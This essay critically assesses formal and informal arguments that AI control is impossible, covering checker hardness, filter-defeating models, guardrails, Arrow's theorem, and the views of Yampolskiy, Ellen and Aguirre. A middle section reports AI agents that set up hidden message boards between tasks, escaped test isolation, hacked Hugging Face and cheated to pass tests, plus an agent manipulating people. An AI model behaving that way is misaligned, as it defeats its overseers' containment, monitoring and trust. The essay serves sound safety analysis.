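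There is evidence that hard-to-verify networks are not just rare exceptions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a result that small random changes to a network's parameters do not make verification easy, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verifying a network run in a loop becomes harder as the limit on the number of rounds grows, and undecidable if there is no limit, even for a network only four units wide. Four units can hold unlimited memory only if their values have unlimited digits, which no real computer provides. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses hardness results of this kind to argue against general guarantees, but grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

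### Yao's "alignment trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and argues that alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao reasons that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet teaching a machine to be safe would require examples covering all the rules. The same reasoning would rule out learning to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either, but networks learn to do it by generalising from incomplete examples. The argument supports only the weaker claim that training on examples gives no certainty.

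Yao then offers five mathematical "pillars". One is a theorem that deciding whether a system acts safely on every input is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in which a single example can prove the answer "no". For inputs of m bits, the theorem also covers any tolerated share of unsafe inputs below 2^(−m). This hardly extends the result, because one failure among the 2^m inputs is already a share of 2^(−m), so a lower tolerance allows no failures.

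Yao argues that society will demand that powerful AI fail less than once in a billion times. The theorem does not cover this demand for inputs of 30 bits (about four characters of text) or more, because 2^(−30) is slightly less than one in a billion. It does cover the demand for shorter inputs, but then there are at most 537 million possible inputs, and a laboratory could try every one. Where the theorem does not apply, a few billion random tests would very probably expose a failure rate above one in a billion, as long as the tests resembled real use.

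Yao answers the objection that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want safety on the worst input, but NP-hardness and coNP-completeness concern the worst network. For the danger score with no negative weights, a designer could prove in one run that the score never exceeds a limit on any input. Yao would need a reason to think that powerful AI systems are among the networks that are hardest to check. One such reason would be an AI deliberately making its successor hard to inspect, but the theorem does not show that this will happen.

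The case also rests on a theorem that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible networks and a random search would never find one. The proof gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with its weights. But if a network's margin exceeds the required level, it still does after any sufficiently small change to the weights. That network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks, which has volume. Yao extends the claim to every positive tolerance, but also reports that 186 of 50,000 randomly sampled simple policies (0.372%) were within a tolerance of 0.01. If the extended claim were true, random sampling should have found none. Safe systems may well be rare, but this theorem doesn't show that they are impossible to find.

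### Filters weaker than the model they guard

People who cannot check a model might still check its inputs and outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove limits on this approach. Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

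This result is stronger than Turing's theorem in one respect, because a single model defeats every fast filter, whereas no single program defeats every halting predictor. But the theorem establishes only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical.

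The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but take at least a chosen amount of computing time to solve. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model, cannot use the model's internal workings, and has to let nearly all innocent prompts through. Ball and colleagues defend the limit on computing time by asking why anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model would still use the untrusted model. But banks employ auditors who could do the bookkeeping themselves, and a slow filter that needs a lot of computing might similarly be worth having for the few decisions that could do great harm.

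For filters on a model's output, they prove that every model has a counterpart of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But they choose the standard of harm as part of the proof, and the filter has no direct access to it. Melo and colleagues instead assume a judge that can always recognise an unacceptable output. The two results are compatible, and in both the difficult part is recognising which outputs are unacceptable.

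Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can achieve safety with filters outside the model, but they prove only that nobody can trust a fast outside filter without knowing something about the model behind it. Their theorems also don't rule out a very strict filter, such as one that released only ten approved replies, though it would bring the same loss of usefulness as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

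*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out to extend Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Vassilev considers an organisation whose policy blocks certain prompts, and treats its guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only when given a proof. The paper's theorem is that, for any such checker, some true statement about the blocked prompts can never be verified. Vassilev infers that every policy will let some harmful prompts through.

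The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a large number. The statement is true of some blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. If the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, somebody could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n this total is far less than n, so the program's output contradicts the statement the checker verified. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any prompt when n is large.

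The unverifiable truth is about how short a program can be, and a guardrail can work without proving it. For example, a simple text search can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "uranium", however long the prompt is. Because the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, Vassilev's theorem applies, and there are facts about the lengths of programs that the checker will never prove. The example is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the theorem does not imply that guardrails must fail.

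Real guardrails do not fit the formal model well either. A classifier can block a prompt that looks suspicious without proving anything. Real systems also limit prompt length, and Vassilev offers a separate theorem for them. Its proof lets n grow without limit. But a program that prints x is only slightly longer than x, so once n is well above the maximum prompt length, the statement is false for every prompt and a checker should not verify it. Choosing n below that maximum might repair the proof, but the result would still be about program length.

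Vassilev's better evidence is the ambiguity of language. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a student's question or a request for help with a crime, and no word search can distinguish between them. This is a serious difficulty for anyone writing a policy about harmful intent, but it does not depend on Gödel's theorem. Neither does Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new harmful prompts and updating the guardrails.

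### When one AI serves many people

Tradeoff theorems concern what an AI should aim at. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share an assistant and must decide what it should do when it thinks one of them is making a mistake. It could speak frankly, drop a hint or stay silent. They rank the options like this, best first:

- Ann: frank, hint, silent
- Ben: hint, silent, frank
- Cara: silent, frank, hint

Ann and Cara prefer frankness to a hint, Ann and Ben prefer a hint to silence, and Ben and Cara prefer silence to frankness. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the assistant does, two of the three would rather it did something else.

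The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a cleverer voting rule will not remove the problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and he set three conditions. If everybody prefers x to y, the group ranking must too. How the group ranks x and y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No one person's ranking may always prevail. No rule meets all these conditions. As with the halting problem, this means that every rule fails for some set of rankings. Majority voting still works for many groups because their rankings produce no cycle, and it would have worked here if Cara had agreed with Ann.

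In 2018, Peter Eckersley applied theorems of this kind to AI and argued, in Großmann's summary, that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. He recommended giving AI uncertain objectives, which might leave some outcomes unranked, instead of one fixed ranking. Later work concerns language models, which developers now train by having people compare pairs of answers and fitting a "reward model" that predicts their choices. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) summarises two of these results. Hollender and Kraiczy found that simple reward models can give a higher score to an answer that is worse in every respect. Qiu proved a theorem related to Arrow's for a system that learns from only a sample of people's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy's result is about one family of models, and developers can try another.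 Qiu's is harder to avoid, because developers cannot collect everyone's preferences on every question.

Arrow's conditions leave several ways out. One is to collect more than rankings. Let each person score the options from 0 to 10:

| | Frank | Hint | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cara | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now the hint wins. This works only if Ann's 9 means about as much as Ben's 9. People who understand the system may also exaggerate their scores.

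Preferences may also be less varied than Arrow allows. Frankness, hints and silence lie on a scale, with hints in the middle. Only Cara ranks hints last. If nobody ranked the middle option last, three people voting by majority could never produce a cycle. But political and moral disagreements do not always lie on one scale.

An AI that serves a single user avoids the problem of combining preferences by breaking Arrow's rule against dictators. This is normal for a personal assistant, though it would be alarming in a government. Yampolskiy takes the idea to an extreme with "personal universes", simulated worlds that would each follow one person's values. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider them at least a conceptual answer to the problem. In the shared world, though, one user's wishes affect other people, so someone has to limit what the AI may do for each user.

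These theorems are much stronger evidence against aligning AI with everybody's values than against controlling it. Ann, Ben and Cara may never agree on how frank the assistant should be and still agree that any of them can switch it off. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which summarises two papers, supports this distinction. It reports a proof that aligning AI to "all human values" is intractable, but it also reports formal guarantees for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. The main obstacle to the broader goal does not apply to this narrower one. The guarantees hold within a mathematical model and allow for some probability of failure, so they do not show that anyone can build a corrigible superintelligence.

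### If a hardness assumption is false

Agarwal's and Yao's results rule out fast checking only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Neither uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so its refutation in October 2026 doesn't affect them. The refutation does undercut a stronger reading of such results, in which the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with capability, as Yao depicts it. coNP-completeness doesn't imply exponential growth. People usually expected it because of ETH, and the refutation showed that they were wrong about 3-SAT.

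Ball and colleagues' theorems assume more than P ≠ NP. Besides time-lock puzzles, some of them assume one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, or public-key encryption. If P = NP, all of these assumptions are false, but they might be false even if P ≠ NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute these assumptions, because the algorithms take far longer than the polynomial time that the theorems allow a filter.

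Ball and colleagues assume only that some secure cryptographic scheme exists, so breaking particular schemes does not refute their assumption. That holds for the threats described in AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, which points out that quantum computers could break most of the public-key encryption now in use, and that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. If someone did refute the assumption, the theorems would no longer apply, as happened to those built on ETH, but outside filters might still fail for other reasons.

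Some of the results do not depend on any unproved hardness assumption. Arrow's and Chaitin's theorems have nothing to do with running time. On verification, Großmann cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind today's language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so neither does this one, even if P = NP. Like the others, though, this result is about the worst case.

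The table lists what each result covers and the further assumption needed to apply it to real AI. The last column gives the version of the impossibility claim that the result supports if that assumption is true.

| Result | Scope | Key bridging assumption | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: nobody can decide in general whether a program will do harm | Every program and input | The checker must handle arbitrary programs and never abstain | No-general-checker |
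| Agarwal: no checker of feedforward networks is sound, complete and fast | The worst case over all networks | P ≠ NP, and the checker must handle the hardest networks | No-general-checker, for fast checkers |
| Yao: verifying safety is coNP-complete | Inputs of m bits, tolerance below 2^(−m) | P ≠ NP, and real systems need a tolerance that low | No-general-checker, for fast checkers |
| *Iterated Narrow Networks*: verification of looped networks is undecidable | Networks run with no limit on rounds | Real systems have unlimited time and numerical precision | No-general-checker |
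| Ball and colleagues: some model defeats every fast prompt filter | At least one model for each source of innocent prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist, and real models resemble the constructed one | No-guarantee, for safety that relies on fast outside filters |
| Vassilev: some truth about blocked prompts is unverifiable | Any proof checker and any infinite set of blocked prompts | A guardrail must prove facts about program length | None |
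| Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" proof | Any agent under explicit control | Control requires obeying even self-contradictory orders | No-design, for that definition of control only |
| Arrow's theorem, as Eckersley and others apply it | Every rule for combining rankings of three or more options | AI must follow one group ranking based on individual rankings alone | None, though it limits what alignment with everybody can mean |

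## Is controlling superintelligence like building a perpetual motion machine?

The formal theorems do not show that every possible superintelligence would escape control in the everyday sense. People who believe every one would escape rely mostly on informal arguments about very capable systems that keep changing for a very long time. Yampolskiy sums up his version of the argument by comparing control to perpetual motion. The case against perpetual motion rests on a long record of failure and a well-tested theory that explains it, so the comparison holds only if the case against AI control has both.

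### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Yampolskiy starts from the fact that AI systems keep improving. They learn, will eventually modify themselves, and have to deal with a changing world and with people who want to misuse them. Someone whose password is stolen can get a new one, but a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody to try again. Developers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right the first time, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which divides the interview into numbered premises, adds the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

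He doesn't think mathematical proof would solve this. Formal verification can approach certainty without reaching it, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code in its surroundings, outside what the developers had verified. He adds that defenders must protect an infinite surface, while an attacker needs only one weak point. Defenders also can't list the attacks to expect, just as squirrels plotting to kill humans would never consider most of the methods humans can think of.

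The demand for zero bugs is too strong, because a bug matters only if it leads to a loss of control. If three safeguards fail independently, each 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. But an intelligent opponent would look for the occasions when all three fail, so their failures would not be independent and the true risk could be far higher. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore most convincing when the AI is the attacker.

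In his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method that controlled it would also control simpler systems. That choice suits a search for a solution but not an argument that none exists, because failure in the hardest case doesn't imply failure in easier ones, such as a superintelligence that cannot rewrite its own code. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work. He grants that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations, though he expects partial control to be insufficient in most.

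According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary, the paper also argues that AI safety "can be reduced to achieving perfect security" for all computer systems, and that perfect security is impossible. This reduction is in the wrong direction. To prove control impossible this way, Yampolskiy would have to show that controlling a superintelligence would give people perfect security, as in the reductions from the halting problem. He argues only that perfect security would be enough to control one, and something less might also be enough. One reader commented under the summary that it discusses the extremes of literal obedience and full delegation, then dismisses everything in between without support.

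### Ellen's perpetual learning machine

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, develops the comparison further in *Designing for perpetual control*. Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine", which keeps changing its own internals in response to the world and can keep itself running without people. At each moment it could change in many ways, so its possible histories branch endlessly. Ellen argues that if only a tiny fraction of the histories that keep the machine running are also safe for humanity, then given enough time the machine will end up in an unsafe one.

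A machine built for perpetual motion stops because it loses energy to its surroundings, whereas Ellen's learning machine would keep running but gradually drift from what its designers intended. Engineers could add mechanisms to correct the drift, but Ellen expects evolution within the machine to make them fail, since the parts that persist will be those that happen to promote their own survival. Ellen accepts that no real machine runs forever. The perpetual learning machine is an idealisation, like Carnot's perfectly efficient engine, and it describes real systems better the longer people need to keep them under control.

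Safe histories are rare, but that doesn't settle whether superintelligence can be controlled, because a machine with working controls doesn't follow a random history. Almost any random rearrangement of a bacterium's molecules would kill it, yet bacteria repair themselves and copy their genes accurately, and unbroken lines of cells have survived for more than three billion years. Ellen could fairly reply that those lines survived without preserving any particular design, since the ancestors of whales walked on land. An AI might likewise keep itself working while drifting away from its original purpose.

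A reader of the essay objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to us. One difference, under Ellen's argument, is that humans depend on conditions, such as breathable air, that a self-sufficient machine would not need. The machine could therefore destroy those conditions and keep running, but it would not necessarily do so. A commenter on Ellen's *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* points out that machines need not stay on Earth and might form a symbiosis with living things, as has happened before in evolution.

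### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, makes a case that depends less on what happens over very long periods. In his paper *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, keep its behaviour within bounds, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

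Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not control a superintelligence in this sense. First, control sets people against the system, which would be faster and better at strategy than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and in too much depth for human control to be meaningful. Third, developers are racing each other and have strong economic reasons to delegate more and more to AI.

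He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company works 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy "quite persuasive". In his retelling, well-meaning employees gradually find ways to work around her because waiting for her decisions would bring the company to a halt. She would certainly lose track of its daily business. But a court can close a company with a single order, however slowly judges work, as long as somebody can enforce it. The analogy therefore shows more clearly how people could lose the ability to understand and override a system than how they could lose the ability to shut it down.

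Aguirre's argument about competition doesn't require the AI to resist anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly holds that control "is not taken; it is given away", and observes that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) measures control by how effectively people can get what they want. By that standard, people could lose control to systems well below superintelligence, and some groups could lose it while others kept it.

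*Control Inversion* is often more cautious than Yampolskiy. It calls control of superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but grants that a path might exist in theory if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and made them more capable step by step. Taking that path would mean reversing most current priorities and practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) limits the conclusion to "the current development path". Aguirre thus defends something close to the no-known-method claim and predicts that developers will not change course in time. If the path he describes exists, the no-design claim is false.

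His earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) traces AI's potential to replace people wholesale to the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and notes that existing systems lacked at least one of these. This suggests another possible way to control very capable systems, which is to leave out one of the three, although some of those systems would not count as superintelligences.

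### A short record of failure

Inventors have been failing to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, but nobody has tried and failed to control a superintelligence, because nobody has had one. Developers have had large language models for less than a decade, and none of these models is clearly a superintelligence.

A comparable record of failed attempts may never exist for superintelligence. When a perpetual motion machine failed, its inventor lost some money and somebody else could try again. If Yampolskiy is right that people get only one chance with superintelligence, nobody could try again after the first decisive failure. The lack of a record is therefore no reason to expect success, but it means the case against AI control has to rest on evidence from weaker systems.

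Yampolskiy's evidence is that, as far as he knows, people have made every large language model do something its developers did not intend. Fridman objected that doing something unintended is a long way from killing millions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage depends on capability, so a system able to affect all of humanity could do damage on that scale when it failed. This is a reasonable warning about using today's safeguards on stronger systems. But a perpetual motion machine that stops has failed at its only purpose, whereas developers can still retrain or switch off a chatbot that a user has tricked into insulting somebody. The record is strong evidence that developers cannot guarantee a model will never misbehave, but much weaker evidence that every kind of control is impossible.

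He also conceded that developers "may succeed and do good job with GPT-5, six, seven". This makes his claim hard to test, since he can accept every success with current models and still predict failure later. Early failures are more informative, because his argument doesn't require them. One occurred in 2026 with a model of roughly the GPT-5 generation.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in July with some safeguards turned down. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of what followed. Its agents, copies of the model working on separate tasks, were supposed to stay isolated from each other and from the internet. They found a way to leave each other messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company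 that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for ways to pass the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), one of its contributors, says about 1,200 agents were involved. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 700 of them took part in the attack itself.

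One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using such a message board in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the discovery was, and the company uncovered the agents' activity only after an alert on 19 July. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of AI escaping human control. He adds that the immediate consequences were limited, but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

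Aguirre's five requirements help distinguish the kinds of control people lost from those they kept. The agents crossed the boundaries OpenAI had set. Staff could read the agents' written reasoning, but for weeks they did not understand what was happening. After the alert, however, OpenAI began shutting down the still-active test runs, and it later locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

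The investigation also found causes that developers can address. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and earlier training had reinforced some elaborate kinds of cheating. OpenAI can stop rewarding the cheating and give agents an acceptable way to give up. Fixing every fault in a perpetual motion machine still leaves a machine that cannot work, but nobody has shown that the same is true of OpenAI's containment.

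Removing those causes did not prevent another breach. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, says the company moved this work offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate across tasks that were meant to be separate.

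The problem affected more than one company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three incidents Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk, including one in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude manipulated people during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, concludes from the July incident that the idea of defending humanity with other AI systems "came up short" in a real test. That seems too strong, because OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the July tests. AI also helped the defenders later, when OpenAI used it to find weaknesses in its own barriers.

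These incidents are good evidence for the no-known-method claim, because they show that a leading developer could not reliably contain models well below superintelligence with the methods it was using. They are much weaker evidence about every possible design, since one company's failure to prevent an incident does not show that no other arrangement could. *Who Can Say No?* also reports a United Nations scientific panel's warning that preventing a critical incident today gives no assurance of controlling more capable systems.

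### Is there a law like the conservation of energy?

Physicists can reject a new design for a perpetual motion machine without finding its flaw, because energy is conserved. A similar law against controlling superintelligence would have to identify something that all control requires and show that people facing a superintelligence can never have enough of it.

One candidate is the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose a system can be disturbed in D different ways and its controller has R possible responses. Suppose too that, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The controller must then use at least one response for D/R or more of the disturbances, and each of these leads to a different outcome. So

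number of outcomes ≥ D/R

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there are at least 4 outcomes, and holding the outcome constant would take 12 responses. If a superintelligence can act in far more ways than people can respond to, the law seems to imply that people can't control some of the results.

This is a valid theorem, but its assumptions often fail. People rarely need a single outcome. If any of A outcomes is acceptable, the bound rules out success only when D/R is greater than A. More importantly, one response can give the same result for many disturbances. Ashby's own example was a tortoise's shell, which makes bites, blows and knocks almost equally harmless. If people cut the power to the only computer running an AI, every plan that depends on that computer fails, however many there are. A superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere beforehand or persuade somebody to leave the power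 on, but Ashby's law can't be used to predict whether it would succeed.

Yampolskiy also appeals to the Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Von Wendt and Ellen quote it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", then give Yampolskiy's premise that people cannot model superintelligent systems. This argument needs a much stronger sense of "model" than the theorem uses. The theorem requires, roughly, that the best simple regulator respond consistently to the system's state. A thermostat can do that by turning on the heating whenever the room is cold, without predicting the weather or representing the walls. People might similarly limit what a superintelligence can reach without being able to predict what it will think.

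The most direct candidate is the gap in capability. Yampolskiy says that "the cognitive gap is too big" at some point, but he doesn't say how to measure the gap or how big is too big. Without those, nobody can derive a testable prediction, whereas James Thomson was able to derive his figure for the freezing point of water from the ban on perpetual motion. To get a testable prediction about control, researchers could have weaker AI systems guard stronger ones, measure how often the guards fail as the gap grows, and predict the failure rate for new pairs of systems. If a simple law correctly predicted the results across many designs, the comparison with thermodynamics would become much stronger.

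*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the immediate danger from an AI system should be measured by how much critical infrastructure it controls rather than by its intelligence. It argues that even a superintelligence that manipulated people into helping it would have to get past institutional and technical barriers, such as physical keys and rules requiring several people to authorise an action. It would also have to wait for experiments to run, so major breakthroughs might take months or years. The paper acknowledges that these barriers can fail in purely digital settings, where a system may use stolen credentials and act at once. The July incident was of that kind, and physical keys on the power grid would not have stopped it.

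Ellen's comparison with energy loss doesn't supply the missing law either. The second law of thermodynamics allows order to last in one place as long as energy comes in from outside. A refrigerator stays cold as long as somebody maintains it and supplies electricity. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it has to run without such help, but people controlling an AI can keep supplying power, spare parts and labour. Ellen needs a different reason to think these would not be enough.

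### How a small risk adds up

The claim that control can't last forever often rests on the idea that even a small risk becomes almost certain to cause failure if people take it often enough. Suppose the chance of permanently losing control is 0.1% every year. The chance of avoiding this for n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% after 100 years and 37% after 1,000. This chance tends towards zero as n grows, so control would almost certainly fail eventually.

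That conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk in year k is rₖ, given that control has lasted until then, the chance that control lasts forever is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

This product is at least 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …). If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so control has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. If no year's risk is 100%, control has some chance of lasting forever exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

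Even if a risk falls every year, the sum of the yearly risks may grow without limit. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on. The table compares the three cases.

| Yearly risk of losing control | Chance control lasts 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0 |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0 |
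| 1%, then halving every year | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

In the middle case, control is sure to fail eventually, but it has an even chance of lasting about 7 × 10²⁹ years, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. The claim that control cannot last forever could therefore be true and make no practical difference. But with a constant risk of 10% a year, control would probably fail within seven years.

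### Why the risk might not keep falling

Halving the risk every year is very demanding, because by the 31st year the risk would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. Self-modification makes this harder, because a system may change much more often than once a year. If it makes 1,000 changes a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the risk over a year is about 31%. If the number of changes doubles every year, developers have to halve the risk of each change every year to keep the yearly risk constant. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and the gap between them and people to keep growing, so in his view the defenders' task gets harder every year.

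A control system can correct only the errors it detects, and it has finite sensors and computing power for detecting them. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen argues that an AI's interactions with the world are too complex for its own hardware to measure and model completely, so some harmful effects would go unnoticed and build up.

Computer engineers can already make some errors as rare as they like. Suppose a machine stores an instruction in three places, each copy has a 0.1% chance of being corrupted during a year, and the machine restores all three to the majority version at the end of the year. The instruction is lost only if at least two copies fail, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of losing the instruction is about 1 in 100 million. If engineers added two copies every year, the yearly risk would fall fast enough for its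 sum over all future years to stay finite.

This works because the machine can compare the copies and because they fail independently. It doesn't help if the original instruction was wrong, or if one attacker can change all the copies. It also doesn't detect harm to the outside world that nobody thought to measure. Ellen has identified a real difficulty, but incomplete measurement alone doesn't prove that the risk has a lower limit. Engineers can make a bridge less likely to collapse by inspecting the parts that bear the load, without tracking every molecule. To establish the not-forever claim, Ellen would have to show that some errors an AI makes will always be undetectable and dangerous, and that their probability cannot fall fast enough.

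More capable AI could also help reduce the risk. The reader who compared humanity to a learning machine noted that greater intelligence increases both the dangers and the ability to deal with them, and thought the balance very uncertain. An AI that people control this year might find weaknesses in next year's model, as OpenAI's models found weaknesses in its new barriers. But people would then have to trust the AI doing the checking, which might miss or hide the new model's faults if it shared them.

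Aguirre expects competition to keep the risk high even if engineers know how to reduce it, because a company that stops to make its systems safer may fall behind its rivals. This may be the most convincing of these reasons for the next few decades, since it doesn't depend on an unproved limit to what engineers can do. But governments could reduce the competitive pressure by holding every company to the same rules, so it isn't a fixed limit like the conservation of energy.

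## What would count as a counterexample, and which claims would it overturn?

A single superintelligence under human control would refute the no-design claim, which is that people could not control any possible design of superintelligence. It would not refute Rice's theorem or show that control can last forever. Each of the five claims needs its own counterexample, and for some of them no observation could provide one.

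### What would refute each claim

A counterexample to the no-general-checker claim would be a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. Turing's argument rules out such a procedure, so no observation could refute the claim. Even if a company's checker classified a billion programs without a mistake, it would still be wrong about some other program.

The proof is a few lines long and mathematicians have known it for ninety years, so an undiscovered error is very unlikely. The bridging assumption that every checker is a program in Turing's sense is less certain. If a physical device could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, the theorem would stand but would not apply to the device. No known physical process can do this, and people could never confirm that a device did from a finite list of right answers. The claims about fast checkers are easier to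 overturn, since a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would disprove the assumption behind Agarwal's and Yao's results.

A counterexample to the no-guarantee claim would be an advanced AI system together with a demonstration, beyond all doubt, that it is safe in the open world. No such demonstration can exist, because any proof about a physical system relies on a model that may be wrong. By that standard, nobody can guarantee the safety of a lift either. A more useful version of the claim is that nobody can be as sure of an advanced AI as engineers are of a passenger aircraft. That version could have a counterexample, which experts would recognise by a well-tested theory of how the system works and a long record of use. Controlling a superintelligence would not automatically refute either version, because people might do so without being able to prove it.

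A counterexample to the claim that no method for controlling superintelligence is known would be a method, so people would have to judge the method as well as the system it produced. One controlled superintelligence would show that the method can work, but not that it is reliable, because a method that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding at the first attempt. Anyone planning to use it again would want repeated successes or a theory that explained the first one.

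A single design for a controllable superintelligent system would overturn the no-design claim, whoever builds it and whatever it costs. No known theorem rules out such a design. People could test whether the system was superintelligent by giving it problems in many fields that no human can solve but whose answers humans can check. Testing control is harder. Operators could use Aguirre's five requirements as a checklist, and could change the system's goals, overrule its decisions and shut it down without warning. If it complied every time, it might be under their control, or it might be complying only until it could refuse. Even a genuine counterexample would not overturn the no-general-checker and no-guarantee claims. It would not overturn the not-forever claim either, unless the no-design claim had counted only permanent control as control.

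The not-forever claim says that for every superintelligence s there is a time t at which people lose control of it (∀s ∃t L(s, t)). It has to be limited to systems that keep running, because if people controlled one for a year and then erased it, they would never have lost control of it. No observation at any finite date can refute the claim, because people could control a system for a thousand years and lose control the year after. The claim that every metal melts at some temperature has the same form, and a piece of metal that is still solid at 3,000 °C does not refute it, because the metal may melt at 3,500 °C. Losing control of one superintelligence would not prove the not-forever claim, since it is about all of them.

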